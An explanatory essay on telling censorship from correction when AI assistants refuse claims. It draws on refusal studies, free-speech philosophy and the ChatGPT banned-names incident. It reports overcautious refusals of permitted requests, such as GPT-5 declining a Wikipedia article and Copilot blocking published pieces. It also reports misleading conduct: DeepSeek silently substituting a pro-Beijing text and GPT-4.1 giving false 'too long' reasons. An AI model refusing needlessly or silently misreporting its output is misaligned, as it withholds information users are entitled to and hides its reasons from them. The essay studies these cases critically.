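# Censorship or correction: how to tell why an AI system will not repeat a claim

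## How a language model comes to refuse a claim

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and many people now ask them questions they used to type into a search engine. When a user asks an assistant to state, repeat or argue for a claim, it sometimes declines, and different reasons for declining can look the same from outside. The claim may be false, in which case declining helps the user and is usually called correction. But the claim may also be true, or a matter of opinion, and the company that runs the assistant, or a government with power over the company, may not want it to appear. Critics often call this censorship, which roughly means suppressing expression that somebody finds dangerous, heretical or bad for their interests.

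Suppose a user types three requests into one assistant:

1. Repeat after me: in a vacuum, a hammer falls faster than a feather.
2. Repeat after me: China imprisoned Liu Xiaobo for what he wrote.
3. Write that Margaret Thatcher was a bad prime minister.

The first claim is false, because without air the two land at the same time. The second is true, but the Chinese government dislikes mention of it. A Beijing court sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison in 2009, largely for his essays and a manifesto he helped write. The third is a judgement that well-informed people in Britain have disagreed about for forty years.

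When asked for information about Liu Xiaobo, a DeepSeek model replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The reply is recorded in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study that asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures. A user cannot tell from this reply whether the system lacked the information, had been trained against false statements about him, or had been trained to avoid the subject. Researchers call the reply a refusal in all three cases. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for any case in which a model declines to answer, whatever the reason.

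The requests also don't specify whether the assistant should assert the claim or only mention it. Asserting a claim means putting it forward as true, while mentioning it means quoting, reporting or discussing it without endorsing it, as a physics teacher does when writing the hammer sentence on the board under "common mistakes". "Repeat after me" most naturally asks for a mention, because the user supplies the words and knows where they came from, so the falsity of the sentence is a poor reason to refuse. The Thatcher request could go either way, since the user may want the assistant's own verdict or one side of a school debate. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls arguing a side in this way a "performative assertion". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives playing devil's advocate and playing a character as examples, and counts them among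 the few exceptions to a strict personal code against lying. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, reaches a similar result by treating truthfulness as a default that a user can override, but only with an explicit instruction. By that standard, a user who explicitly asks for the hammer sentence should get it, perhaps with a note that it is wrong.

### Where a refusal can arise

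In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model until it predicts the next fragment well. The model learns facts and styles from this text, and tends to leave out what the text leaves out. Developers filter the text themselves, and some of it had already been censored before they collected it. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not when it was in Traditional Chinese. The models could have learned this from their training text without anyone at a Western company deciding on it.

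Outright refusals mostly come from the next stage, post-training. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage as repeated rounds of fine-tuning on examples and training on ratings. In fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, written by people or by another model. In training on ratings, people or another model compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. If enough of the example answers to some class of request begin "I'm sorry, but", the model will begin its answers to new requests of that class the same way. Some developers also write a description of the character they want the model to have and train towards it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is one such document, and it describes itself as having a "crucial role" in Claude's training.

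A developer can also change the system prompt without changing the model itself. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and the user usually can't see it. One line in it can rule out a subject, and whoever wrote that line can delete it the next day.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model or what comes out. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, scores a text for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, and flags it if a score is too high. ChatGPT appears to run both the user's prompt and the model's reply through this endpoint, according to Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. A block in ChatGPT can therefore come from the filter rather than the model. Filters are often bad at distinguishing between asserting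 something and mentioning it. Yadav and colleagues note that automated moderation sometimes flags counterspeech, which mentions abuse in order to answer it. When Dai and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the endpoint, it flagged biographical text on Joe Biden's family that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died.

### The forms it takes

| Form | What the user gets | Likely origin |
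|---|---|---|
| Error message | An error code and no reply | A filter |
| Canned reply | A fixed sentence, identical for unrelated requests | A filter; sometimes fine-tuning |
| Generated refusal | A refusal that the model composes, with wording that varies | Fine-tuning or the system prompt |
| Deflection | Something other than what the user asked for, such as a summary or a new topic | Fine-tuning or the system prompt |
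| Omission | An answer with a relevant part missing and no notice of the gap | Any stage, pretraining included |
| Abstention | A statement that the system lacks the knowledge to answer reliably | Gaps in the pretraining text, plus fine-tuning to admit them |
| Correction | A contradiction of the claim, with a better-supported one in its place | Pretraining, plus fine-tuning for accuracy |

The first three rows follow Noels and colleagues, who tried to infer the mechanism behind a refusal from its form. Errors are easy to spot. DeepSeek's interface, for example, returns the words "Content Exists Risk" and classes the request as invalid, even when its format is correct. To find canned replies, Noels and colleagues counted how often the same text came back for different people. They treated errors and canned replies as signs of a filter and attributed everything else to fine-tuning.

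A refusal in stock wording doesn't always come from a filter, because a model can learn a phrase in fine-tuning and then produce it word for word. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. GPT-4o and two Llama models refused in the oldest style, mostly giving no reason and often using template-like wording. Generated refusals also vary by chance, so a user who tries once can't tell how often the model refuses. GPT-4.1 had repeated the Wikipedia article "Anti-abortion movements" without trouble, but when Dai and colleagues submitted it another hundred times, it refused 75 times.

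Deflection and omission are harder to notice because the reply may not look like a refusal. Li and colleagues distinguish replies that only offer some other help (55% of the refusals they collected) from replies that supply it (39%). The second kind can be useful, but it can also leave a user unaware that the original request was not met. In a starker case, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it returned a different text that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", without indicating that it had made a substitution. Soft suppression is a convenient name for this kind of withholding, whether by omission, deflection, vagueness or a false answer.

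A correction hardly feels like a refusal, because it gives the user a reason they can check. A user who asks for the hammer sentence, for example, is told instead that the two objects land together.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Von Recum and colleagues classify refusals by whether the system lacked the means to comply or had a rule against it. They gathered refusals from public datasets that developers use for post-training and divided them into 16 categories. The "cannot" categories cover requests for an output the model has no way to produce (such as an image from a text-only model), tasks beyond its skill, requests that make no sense, and missing information, such as an event after the training data ends or a fact that nobody knows. The "should not" categories cover requests that would break the law, invade someone's privacy, spread hazardous information or produce explicit or offensive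 material, along with anything the system prompt forbids.

The wording of a refusal does not show whether the model is unable to answer or has been made not to. "I cannot answer that question" might come from a small model whose training text never mentioned Liu Xiaobo, or from a model whose developer has ruled him out as a topic. Both reasons can also apply at once, as when a user asks a text-only model for a gory picture. When four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they chose four or more categories between them. The researchers had deliberately selected difficult cases. In their larger set of 8,650, 72% had a single label, but a language model had suggested labels first, which may have made agreement look easier than it is. Much of the difficulty arose because many refusals included no reason,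 so the annotators had to guess one from the request.

A stated reason is not always much better. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat more than 3,000 Wikipedia articles and found that about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, a "cannot" reason. One of these refusals was for the long article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet GPT-4.1 repeated more than 380 longer articles. Li and colleagues found almost the reverse, with 70% of refusals appealing to ethics, 23% giving no reason, 6% citing the model's own rules and 1% citing inability. But their prompts asked for help with things like violent crime, so those shares are weak evidence of how models would word a refusal to repeat the Thatcher sentence.

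Examining a model's internal activity can partly show why it refuses. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might include requests for the phone number of a fictional person (which the model cannot know), for that of a real private person (which it should not give), and for two harmless things in nearly the same words. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt, then subtracted the activity for each harmless prompt from the activity for its matching refusal prompt. The average difference for each type of refusal is its "refusal direction". On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the two directions scored between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were closest. Clear signs of the reason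 for refusing appeared only in the last layers, where the "should not" direction favoured words like *legal* and *privacy*.

Son and colleagues interpret this as the model first committing to refuse and then specifying why. If they are right, the apology at the start of a refusal gives almost no information about the reason for it. However, they kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the pattern may be less clear in borderline cases.

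The hammer sentence doesn't fit well under either "cannot" or "should not". Any model can produce it, and a developer is unlikely to write a policy about hammers. The nearest of von Recum and colleagues' categories is "Invalid Premise", for requests that are contradictory, illogical or garbled, but the sentence is clear and simply false, so it doesn't fit there either. "Cannot" and "should not" were categories for sorting refusals in general, and refusing a claim because it is false needs a separate category.

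### Truth-tuning and content moderation

Truth-tuning is training or instructing a model so that its statements match the evidence more closely, such as teaching it that hammers and feathers fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Content moderation is restricting output under a policy about which content is acceptable. A rule against discussing Liu Xiaobo, for example, would apply equally to true and false sentences about him.

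A developer's written policy can separate factual accuracy from refusal. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, has one part for factual accuracy, "Do the best work", and another, "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI intends to cover every reason for refusing a request. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also treats factual errors and harmful instructions as separate sources of harm, and it links refusal to harmful instructions.

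In training, the separation is much harder to see. A developer who wants the model to stop repeating the hammer myth can write example answers that correct it, have raters mark down answers that repeat it, add a line to the system prompt, or filter the output. A developer who wants silence about Liu Xiaobo can do the same four things. The training procedure receives texts and scores but not the reasons for the scores, and a rater who marks down a sentence about Liu may think it false or may be applying a rule. Son and colleagues fine-tuned the same models for both kinds of refusal, first on questions beyond the models' knowledge and then on safety. When they reversed the order, the models refused unsafe requests at high rates but lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers, so training poorly for one aim can damage the other.

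The methods are not fully interchangeable. Son and colleagues used a different published method for each kind of refusal, and OpenAI says that different behaviours often need different techniques. Still, knowing that a company fine-tuned its model, or that raters shaped it, does not reveal the company's aim.

The developer may not have intended a refusal at all. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour nobody intended, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then respond badly to new requests. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-5 decline to repeat the Wikipedia article "Tech bro", which has a section on the political influence of technology executives, saying it contained recent claims about real people that might be inaccurate. That reason suggests training for accuracy, but GPT-5 repeated plenty of other articles about public figures and recent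 events, so the refusal could equally come from caution about politics, or from a habit of not spreading rumours that carried over to an encyclopedia.

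## What counts as censorship, and whether a refusal can be censorship

Noels and colleagues treat open refusals as signs of "hard censorship", and one of their examples is a reply stating that the model has no data on people. By that standard, an assistant that has no information about Liu Xiaobo censors him as much as one instructed not to discuss him. Writers on free speech have used "censorship" both more widely and far more narrowly.

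### Only states censor

The novelist Ayn Rand gave the narrowest account. "No private action is censorship," she wrote in a passage reprinted in the Ayn Rand Lexicon entry *Censorship*, because only a government can silence someone or suppress a publication. In her view, a publisher who rejects a book or a business that won't advertise in a magazine that insults it is only declining to fund opinions it dislikes. The Libertarianism.org entry *Censorship* also defines the word as coercive silencing by political authorities. On this account, a company that chooses on its own to train its assistant to avoid discussing Liu Xiaobo censors nobody, but the same training under government orders would be censorship.

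Governments have powers that companies lack. During the First World War the United States convicted and imprisoned Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official, over a pamphlet that urged draftees to resist conscription. A newspaper could have refused to print the pamphlet, but it couldn't have locked him up, and he could have tried another newspaper. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Blacklists Are Not Censorship* argues that if every refusal to deal with someone is censorship, the charge loses its moral force against governments. The Institute also defends a public library that filtered web pages, comparing the filter to a decision not to subscribe to *Hustler*. In its view, even a public body can select material without censoring, as long as it leaves people free to publish and read elsewhere.

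Some private acts look like censorship to almost everyone. In *Free Speech and Non-State Censors*, the opening chapter of *Private Censorship* (2024), the philosopher J.P. Messina points to the German students who burned "anti-German" books in 1933 on their own initiative. In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, Cohen and Cohen imagine a private-school teacher who tells the girls to keep quiet during a lesson on abortion because they have nothing of value to contribute. They also note that if only states could censor, the phrase "government censorship" would be redundant.

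An outsider cannot always tell where the state's involvement ends. Rand described a federal commissioner who never comments on any programme, while a friend from Washington tells a television executive which producer the commissioner dislikes. Rand thought this more effective than an open ban. Someone who believes that only the state can censor would need to know whether anyone had passed on such a hint before classifying a refusal, and a chatbot's user has no way to find out.

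### Every selection is censorship

The literary scholar Stanley Fish argues in his 1994 essay *There Is No Such Thing as Free Speech* that restriction makes expression possible, because a person who asserts one thing has to exclude others. His favourite example is *Areopagitica*, John Milton's seventeenth-century plea against the licensing of books, in which Milton says near the end that toleration does not extend to Catholics. Fish thinks everyone has such an exception and only its content varies, whereas Milton's admirers treat the passage as an embarrassing lapse. In the interview *There is no such thing as free speech*, Fish told Lowe and Jonson (1998) that "free speech is what's left over" after the exclusions, and that the decision about what to exclude is always political.

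Language models fit this picture rather well. Each time a model writes a word, it excludes nearly every possible continuation, and its developer has already chosen the training texts, example answers and raters. On this view, declining to write the hammer sentence and declining to discuss Liu Xiaobo would be the same kind of exclusion, made for different purposes.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that if "censorship" covers every process that shapes what people are able to say, the concept no longer distinguishes anything. People still use the word as an accusation. Schauer's explanation is that they first decide who ought to control some piece of content and then apply the word to whoever controls it wrongly. In American disputes over arts funding, for instance, people disagree about whether politicians or artists should decide who gets the grants. This account of Schauer's essay,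 "The Ontology of Censorship", comes from Robert Post's introduction to *Censorship and Silencing*, the 1998 Getty collection that includes the essay.

This explains why two people can agree on every fact about a refusal and still disagree over whether to call it censorship. Both may accept that physicists should have the last word on falling hammers, while one thinks a company may decide whether its product criticises Margaret Thatcher and the other thinks the user should. They still have to settle who should decide by arguing about competence and professional independence, because calling the refusal "censorship" doesn't answer that question.

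Post objects that the all-selection view blurs differences people care about, such as the one between James Joyce struggling to publish *Ulysses* and a legal-aid client struggling to be heard by a lawyer. Cohen and Cohen accept some of that blurring. On their definition, an agent censors whenever it intentionally withholds from another some liberty to communicate, so a committee chair who keeps a queue and anyone who hangs up on a telemarketer both count. But the definition requires intention. If a model avoids a subject only because its training text happened to avoid it, and no one at the company chose that result, the company has not censored anyone in their sense.

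### Messina's definition

Messina begins with a definition close to Cohen and Cohen's: a censor intentionally stops someone from expressing or accessing an idea, or makes it burdensome to do so. This definition would include a professor who docks marks from students for speaking without raising a hand and an editor who rejects a weak article, though few people would call either a censor.

Messina's revised definition of censorship is the "attempted suppression of expressive content" on the grounds that it is dangerous, that it threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or that it would damage the material interests of whoever is suppressing it.

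For Messina, an attempt to suppress speech can be censorship even if it fails. Schenck's pamphlet found far more readers after his conviction than it would have otherwise, but Messina still counts the conviction as censorship. Cohen and Cohen disagree, because they think a speaker who manages to keep speaking has not been censored. The difference matters for chatbots because a user who meets a refusal can often find the same facts elsewhere within a minute. On Messina's definition, a refusal can still be censorship even if it is easy to get around.

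Suppression means bypassing a person's judgement, for example by threatening the speaker or by destroying or hiding the material. Talking someone out of a view doesn't count, because the person is responding to reasons. A surgeon who removes a patient's tonsils isn't censoring the patient either, even though the patient can't speak for a while.

The phrase "expressive content" covers writing, songs and pictures as well as speech. Because it doesn't mention a speaker, the definition can apply even when it is hard to say who has been silenced.

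The hard cases differ in their grounds. The professor's rule has nothing to do with what students say, since a student with a raised hand can say the same thing. The editor has limited pages and wants better articles in them. Neither is censoring on those grounds, but a broadcaster that cuts content can be. The American network CBS cut a short musical number about Chinese censorship from its drama *The Good Fight*, and viewers saw a notice that CBS had censored the content. Messina thinks the network was protecting its business. Editors and broadcasters both decide what the public gets to see, and whether a particular decision is censorship depends on the reason for it.

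The definition's list doesn't include falsity, so a developer who trains a model not to assert the hammer sentence purely because it is false is not censoring it. Mixed cases do count as censorship. For example, a developer who blocks a false claim about a vaccine because people might die from believing it is suppressing the claim as dangerous, even though it is also false.

Historians have pointed out that real censors didn't always fit the definition. Robert Darnton found that officials called censors often worked like editors, approving books they admired and sparing the public bad ones. Messina replies that these officials did two jobs under one name. The same could be true of the people who rate a chatbot's answers. A rater may mark down one answer for clumsy prose and the next for discussing a forbidden subject, so the definition has to apply to each decision rather than to the rater's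 job as a whole.

The clause about material interests is the weakest part of Messina's definition. In *Does it take a government to censor?* (2024), a review of the book in the Washington Examiner, the philosopher Oliver Traldi imagines a gardening magazine whose editor drops a piece on identity politics because subscribers want flowers and would cancel. That doesn't seem like censorship, or at least not the kind that worries people, but it fits the definition because the editor is protecting the magazine's income. Messina could answer that the editor is only keeping to the subject, like a biology professor who cuts short a diatribe about arms manufacturers. But Traldi's editor is acting to keep subscribers, and Messina's definition depends on the reason for the decision. Under this definition, a garden centre whose chatbot refuses the Thatcher request to avoid annoying customers would also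 be a censor.

That verdict is easier to accept because the definition does not imply blame. Messina says it is descriptive, and that whether someone is censoring is a separate question from whether they are right to do so. Suppose the CBS scene had instead shown accurately, step by step, how to build a bomb from household goods, and then shown the bomb going off at a rally modelled on a real upcoming one. Executives who cut the scene would be suppressing it as dangerous, which is censorship, but they would be right to do so if violence were nearly certain to follow the broadcast. The example does not settle how sure they would need to be. Messina, citing the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, adds that people who silence their critics have less reason to trust their own beliefs.

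Friedland reads the definition differently in *Caveat Censor*, a review of the book, and thinks Messina treats censorship as morally dubious from the start. This reading has some merit, because most of Messina's examples are ugly and the word now sounds like an accusation. But according to Kemp, in *The Meaning of Censorship*, until well into the nineteenth century the word mainly recalled, usually with approval, the Roman officials who ran the census and watched over public morals.

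Friedland also lists five questions that Messina would ask about a private censor. Does it have a legitimate aim, such as a duty to investors or a creative vision? Does it act openly? Does it hold a monopoly in practice? Are its penalties proportionate? Do people still feel free to voice unpopular views? A chatbot that silently leaves out a fact does worse on openness than one that refuses and gives its reason, even if both companies have the same motive.

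### The trouble with "dangerous"

Since the definition includes danger as one of the grounds for censorship, an assistant appears to be censoring when it withholds bomb-making instructions, suicide methods or the recipe for a nerve agent. Many people will take this as proof that the definition is wrong.

Messina's own examples make it hard for a defender to exclude bomb instructions from "expressive content" by saying they are closer to a tool than to an opinion. In one example, news organisations suppressed stories containing home recipes for soap because the recipes would have let readers do without the advertisers' products. Soap recipes are also closer to a tool than to an opinion, so if they count as expressive content, bomb instructions do too.

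Narrowing "dangerous" works better. Schenck's pamphlet alarmed the authorities because it might persuade readers, whereas bomb instructions endanger bystanders whatever the reader believes. If the clause covered only danger that works through persuasion, most safety refusals would no longer count as censorship, but neither would Messina's bomb scene. Some troubling refusals would also be excluded. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines models that decline to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, and they mostly withhold practical advice. If a company withheld such advice because it considered rule-breaking dangerous, the narrower clause would not cover the refusal, even if the rule were indefensible.

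Another possible definition, which Elford (2026) mentions but does not adopt in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, is that censorship disallows speech as well as suppressing it. A state that bans a pamphlet claims the authority to say what people may publish. An assistant that won't write bomb instructions claims no such authority over its user, so its refusal wouldn't be censorship. But neither would a company's own decision to keep its assistant quiet about Liu Xiaobo, as long as the company claimed no authority over what anyone else said. This definition is therefore close to the state-only account and shares its difficulties.

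Accepting the label "censorship" causes fewer problems. In the descriptive sense, a company that censors bomb instructions withholds them because it thinks they are dangerous. That is true, and the company would readily admit it. The remaining problem is that a critic can use the word neutrally and let the audience hear an accusation. The remedy is to state the reason for each refusal, because a refusal meant to protect bystanders and one meant to protect a ruling party both fit the definition but have little else in common.

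### Who is silenced?

In July 2025 Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, told a radio station that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) reports the remark, which followed a controversy over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. It suggests a quick argument that no refusal by a chatbot can be censorship:

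1. Censorship always silences a speaker who has a right to speak.
2. A language model has no right to speak.
3. When a model refuses, nobody but the model loses the chance to speak.
4. So a refusal censors nobody.

It is easy to leave out the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The claim that models have no right to speak is the best supported. Brown (2026) surveys the debate in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Christian List allows that an AI system could be an agent if it represented the world, had something like motives and acted on both. But he thinks that to have rights for its own sake it would also need consciousness, which current computers lack. John Basl and Joseph Bowen reach a similar conclusion, arguing that only beings with well-being can hold moral rights and that only conscious beings have well-being. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts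 that anyone can say whether AI is conscious, since the leading theories imply different answers.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), whom Brown also discusses, deny that models can make assertions. In their view, a speaker can assert something only if others can sanction that speaker and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A chatbot is no worse off when it loses its users' trust. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a model that writes the hammer sentence hasn't asserted it, though a reader may well take it as an assertion and believe it.

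Some legal scholars are more generous to machines. Garvey points out that people also speak from unconscious emotion, without reflecting first. Brown answers that people can still reflect on what they said and take it back, and doubts that AI systems can. Lawmakers could give a model rights anyway to protect human interests, as they do with companies. But the case for those rights would then rest on the people who use or build the model, so it makes sense to look at those people directly.

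The claim that censorship always silences a rights-holding speaker is much weaker. Karl Marx had been dead for fifty years when the German students burned his books. American courts have also considered the people who want to receive the speech. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that denying a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist invited by a university to speak, limited the rights of those who wanted to hear him. *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* cites, protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes more generally that a restriction needs justifying if listeners want the speech, even when its source has no constitutional rights, as would be the case with a chatbot.

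The claim that nobody else loses anything may be wrong, because a user who wants help to speak might. If an assistant won't write that Thatcher was a bad prime minister, the user can still write it and publish it anywhere. The philosopher Sarah Fisher would add that the missing text was never fully the user's own speech, because the model makes so many of the detailed choices about wording. Her argument is less persuasive for "repeat after me" requests, where the user has already supplied every word, but that user hardly needs the help. A user struggling to write in a second language loses more. Cohen and Cohen, writing about social media, would reply that such a person can use other outlets, even if they are worse or more expensive. On the whole, a user whose request is refused resembles the client of a speechwriter who has turned down a job. The refusal may be annoying or unfair, but it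 isn't censorship unless the speechwriter is trying to keep the speech from its audience.

A reader who wants information has a better complaint. A user who is refused an answer about Liu Xiaobo remains free to say anything about him but has less information to draw on. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Brown argues that this frustrates an interest that free speech exists to protect. The European Convention on Human Rights covers the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. Rubén Marciel, another philosopher Brown draws on, gives two democratic reasons for such a right: citizens need information to press their own views competently, and they need other citizens to be well informed too, so that those citizens don't push for harmful policies. The second reason implies that a refusal can matter to people who never used the chatbot.

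Sometimes a refusal also holds back the words of an identifiable author. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two published pieces on AI in the Gaza war: an article in the magazine *+972* about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and a report from the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Copilot declined both requests, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny retried before submitting the paper. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. Both pieces were still published and free to read online, but Copilot would not pass on their content to a reader who had asked for it. Messina counts the removal of CBS's musical number as censorship even though it, too, was available elsewhere.

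El Touny could not establish Microsoft's reason. The paper suggests that the developer had blocked sensitive geopolitical material, or that the system treated violent content as hazardous or too graphic for some users. Any of these could fit Messina's definition. A crude filter that reacted to words about killing would fit it less easily if no one at Microsoft had considered articles of this kind. Copilot's own explanation doesn't settle the matter, because the reasons models give for refusing are often unreliable. The comparison with the other chatbots does show that the task was possible and that the rest of the industry had no common rule against it.

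The developer may also be a speaker. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court described social media companies' decisions about which posts to display as expressive choices. Brown thinks that training a chatbot to recommend professional help to suicidal users is at least as expressive as writing a moderation policy. EFF, a digital rights group, made a related argument in a court brief, giving the example of a developer that instructs raters to reward answers in line with the scientific consensus on climate change. Brown also sees a reason for doubt, because the usual American test requires expressive conduct to carry a message that its audience would recognise, and a user who meets a block on sexual content may not take it as a message.

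A developer can be a censor even if it is the one speaking. CBS, for example, was exercising its own editorial freedom when it cut the musical number. The developer's right to speak affects who may interfere with its decision, but whether the decision is censorship depends on the reasons for it.

### A company's choice and a state's order

Messina thinks private censorship deserves a different response from state censorship, even where both do harm. Governments have a long record of expanding narrow powers over speech into broad ones. People can also usually escape a private censor by going elsewhere, as El Touny did by opening another chatbot, whereas a law applies to every company in the country. A government that forces companies to carry speech they dislike also interferes with their freedom. El Touny asks what would happen to someone whose employer or country offered only Copilot. Messina's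 question about monopoly covers that case, and a company in that position would have more to justify.

When a state imposes the refusal, the state is the censor, and the developer, like the reader, has grounds to complain. The refusal may read the same on the screen. If DeepSeek's managers had decided, without outside pressure, that Liu Xiaobo was bad for business, they would have been censoring in the way CBS did. If they were carrying out an order, the government was censoring through them. A company that guesses what officials want and complies before they ask falls somewhere between the two. FIRE, an American free speech group, sees this danger in a letter that Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote about chatbot answers. The group says Bailey's letter was a way of telling every developer that a single politically sensitive answer could bring an investigation.

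Not every state rule on chatbots is an attack on readers, however. Brown imagines two rules: one bans chatbots that give out weapons instructions or generate dangerous conspiracy theories, and the other requires developers to show that their chatbots present a range of views on controversial subjects. Both rules violate the right to information if it means that governments should not interfere, but the right might require both if it means that governments must help citizens become well informed. Brown does not choose between these readings, so anyone who objects to such a rule on readers' behalf has to defend the first.

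### Refusal as power

El Touny puts less weight on definitions. *Silenced by Design* describes refusal as "a site of power", meaning that companies use it to decide what people may know, and explains much of it as risk management. A controversial answer could bring a lawsuit or a scandal, so the company trains its model not to give one, and the user goes without an answer. If that is the motive, many refusals that companies present as safety measures fall under Messina's material interests clause. El Touny offers little direct evidence of what companies intend and argues mostly from their incentives and from comparisons with past censorship.

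*Blind Refusal* considers the cumulative effect such refusals could have. People have long shared practical knowledge about unjust rules in public forums, where the answers stay available to others. If people ask chatbots instead, the forums stop growing, and the chatbots may refuse to give the answers the forums would have held. The public would then know less, even though no single refusal silenced anyone. This is a prediction, and much depends on whether people really do abandon the forums. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar but more abstract argument that chatbots do not qualify as proper participants in moral argument but still affect their human users' capacity to take part in it.

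The argument about silenced speakers misses some things that a focus on power reveals, especially how few companies make these decisions and how little users can see of them. But a company also exercises power over what people read when its assistant tells millions of users that the hammer and the feather land together. El Touny accepts that some refusals are necessary, as when someone plainly intends harm, and recommends that the assistant then explain why it is refusing and offer an alternative where it can. Distinguishing those refusals from objectionable ones requires examining the reasons for them.

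## What counts as correcting an output

An assistant corrects the hammer sentence when it tells the user who asked for it that both objects land together. An error message that ends the chat is not a correction, even if the claim that triggered it was equally false. A study that counted only falsehoods would score the two replies the same, because neither contains one.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

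A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A speaker is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the things they call "70% likely" turn out to be true.

A pupil who believes that a hammer falls faster than a feather even in a vacuum, but writes in an exam that they land together because the teacher wants that answer, is being accurate but dishonest. Writing down the mistaken belief would have been honest. Calibration is a property of many statements taken together. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and sees rain on seven of them, is perfectly calibrated. A quiz contestant who feels certain of ten answers and gets nine right is more accurate than the forecaster but worse calibrated.

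Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define accuracy and honesty for machines, using "truthful" for a system whose statements are accurate:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system with no false beliefs is therefore also truthful. Evans and colleagues would rather hold developers to truthfulness than to honesty, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the facts without working out what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. They also worry about "strategic delusion", where a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for stating a particular falsehood can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A model trained to believe that Liu Xiaobo never went to prison would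 pass an honesty test when it said so.

Correction is mainly about accuracy, but it can also involve calibration. A claim can be overstated without being false, so changing "certainly" to "probably" can be a correction too. Evans and colleagues would sometimes fault a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true if its wording suggested far more confidence than was warranted.

### What a correction needs

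A correction has three parts: a standard of truth, a finding that the claim fails it, and either a better answer or an admission that nobody has one.

The standard has to be a way to tell whether the claim is true, regardless of who wants it to be. For the hammer and the feather, it is the experiment that the astronaut David Scott carried out on the Moon in 1971.

The finding means that someone, or some process, has compared this particular claim with the evidence. GPT-5's reason for not repeating the article "Tech bro" was that some of its claims might be inaccurate. That reason appeals to a standard of truth, but a possible error is a reason to check the article, not yet a finding against it.

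An AI system can correct a claim without knowing the right answer, as in "That date is wrong, and I don't know the right one."
Answering only "I don't know" is an abstention, because it leaves open whether the claim was false.

Replacing an output counts as correcting it only if the original has been found to be wrong. When DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with Beijing's view of the island, nothing in the reply showed that the original was mistaken. If replacement alone were enough, any propagandist who swapped one sentence for another would be correcting the record.

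Blocking needs none of these parts, since a filter can stop a reply merely because it contains a certain string of letters. A correction also usually mentions the claim it contradicts, so the user sees both the claim and the correction and can disagree. In Messina's terms, a correction addresses the user's judgement, while a block bypasses it.

An assistant can also "correct" a claim that is true, which misinforms the user and may do more damage than refusing. But a mistaken correction at least gives the user an answer to look up, which an error message does not.

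### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with "I'm unable to produce a response" or a similar error. 404 Media reported that it also ended the chat, even if the name came up in the middle of a conversation or the user spelled it backwards. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. A press report in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule applied to the model's output.

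Hood's name was probably the first on the list. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower. He threatened to sue in 2023, and according to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the falsehood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader pointed out the block on Hood's name about a month after the threat, a year and a half before the other names attracted attention.

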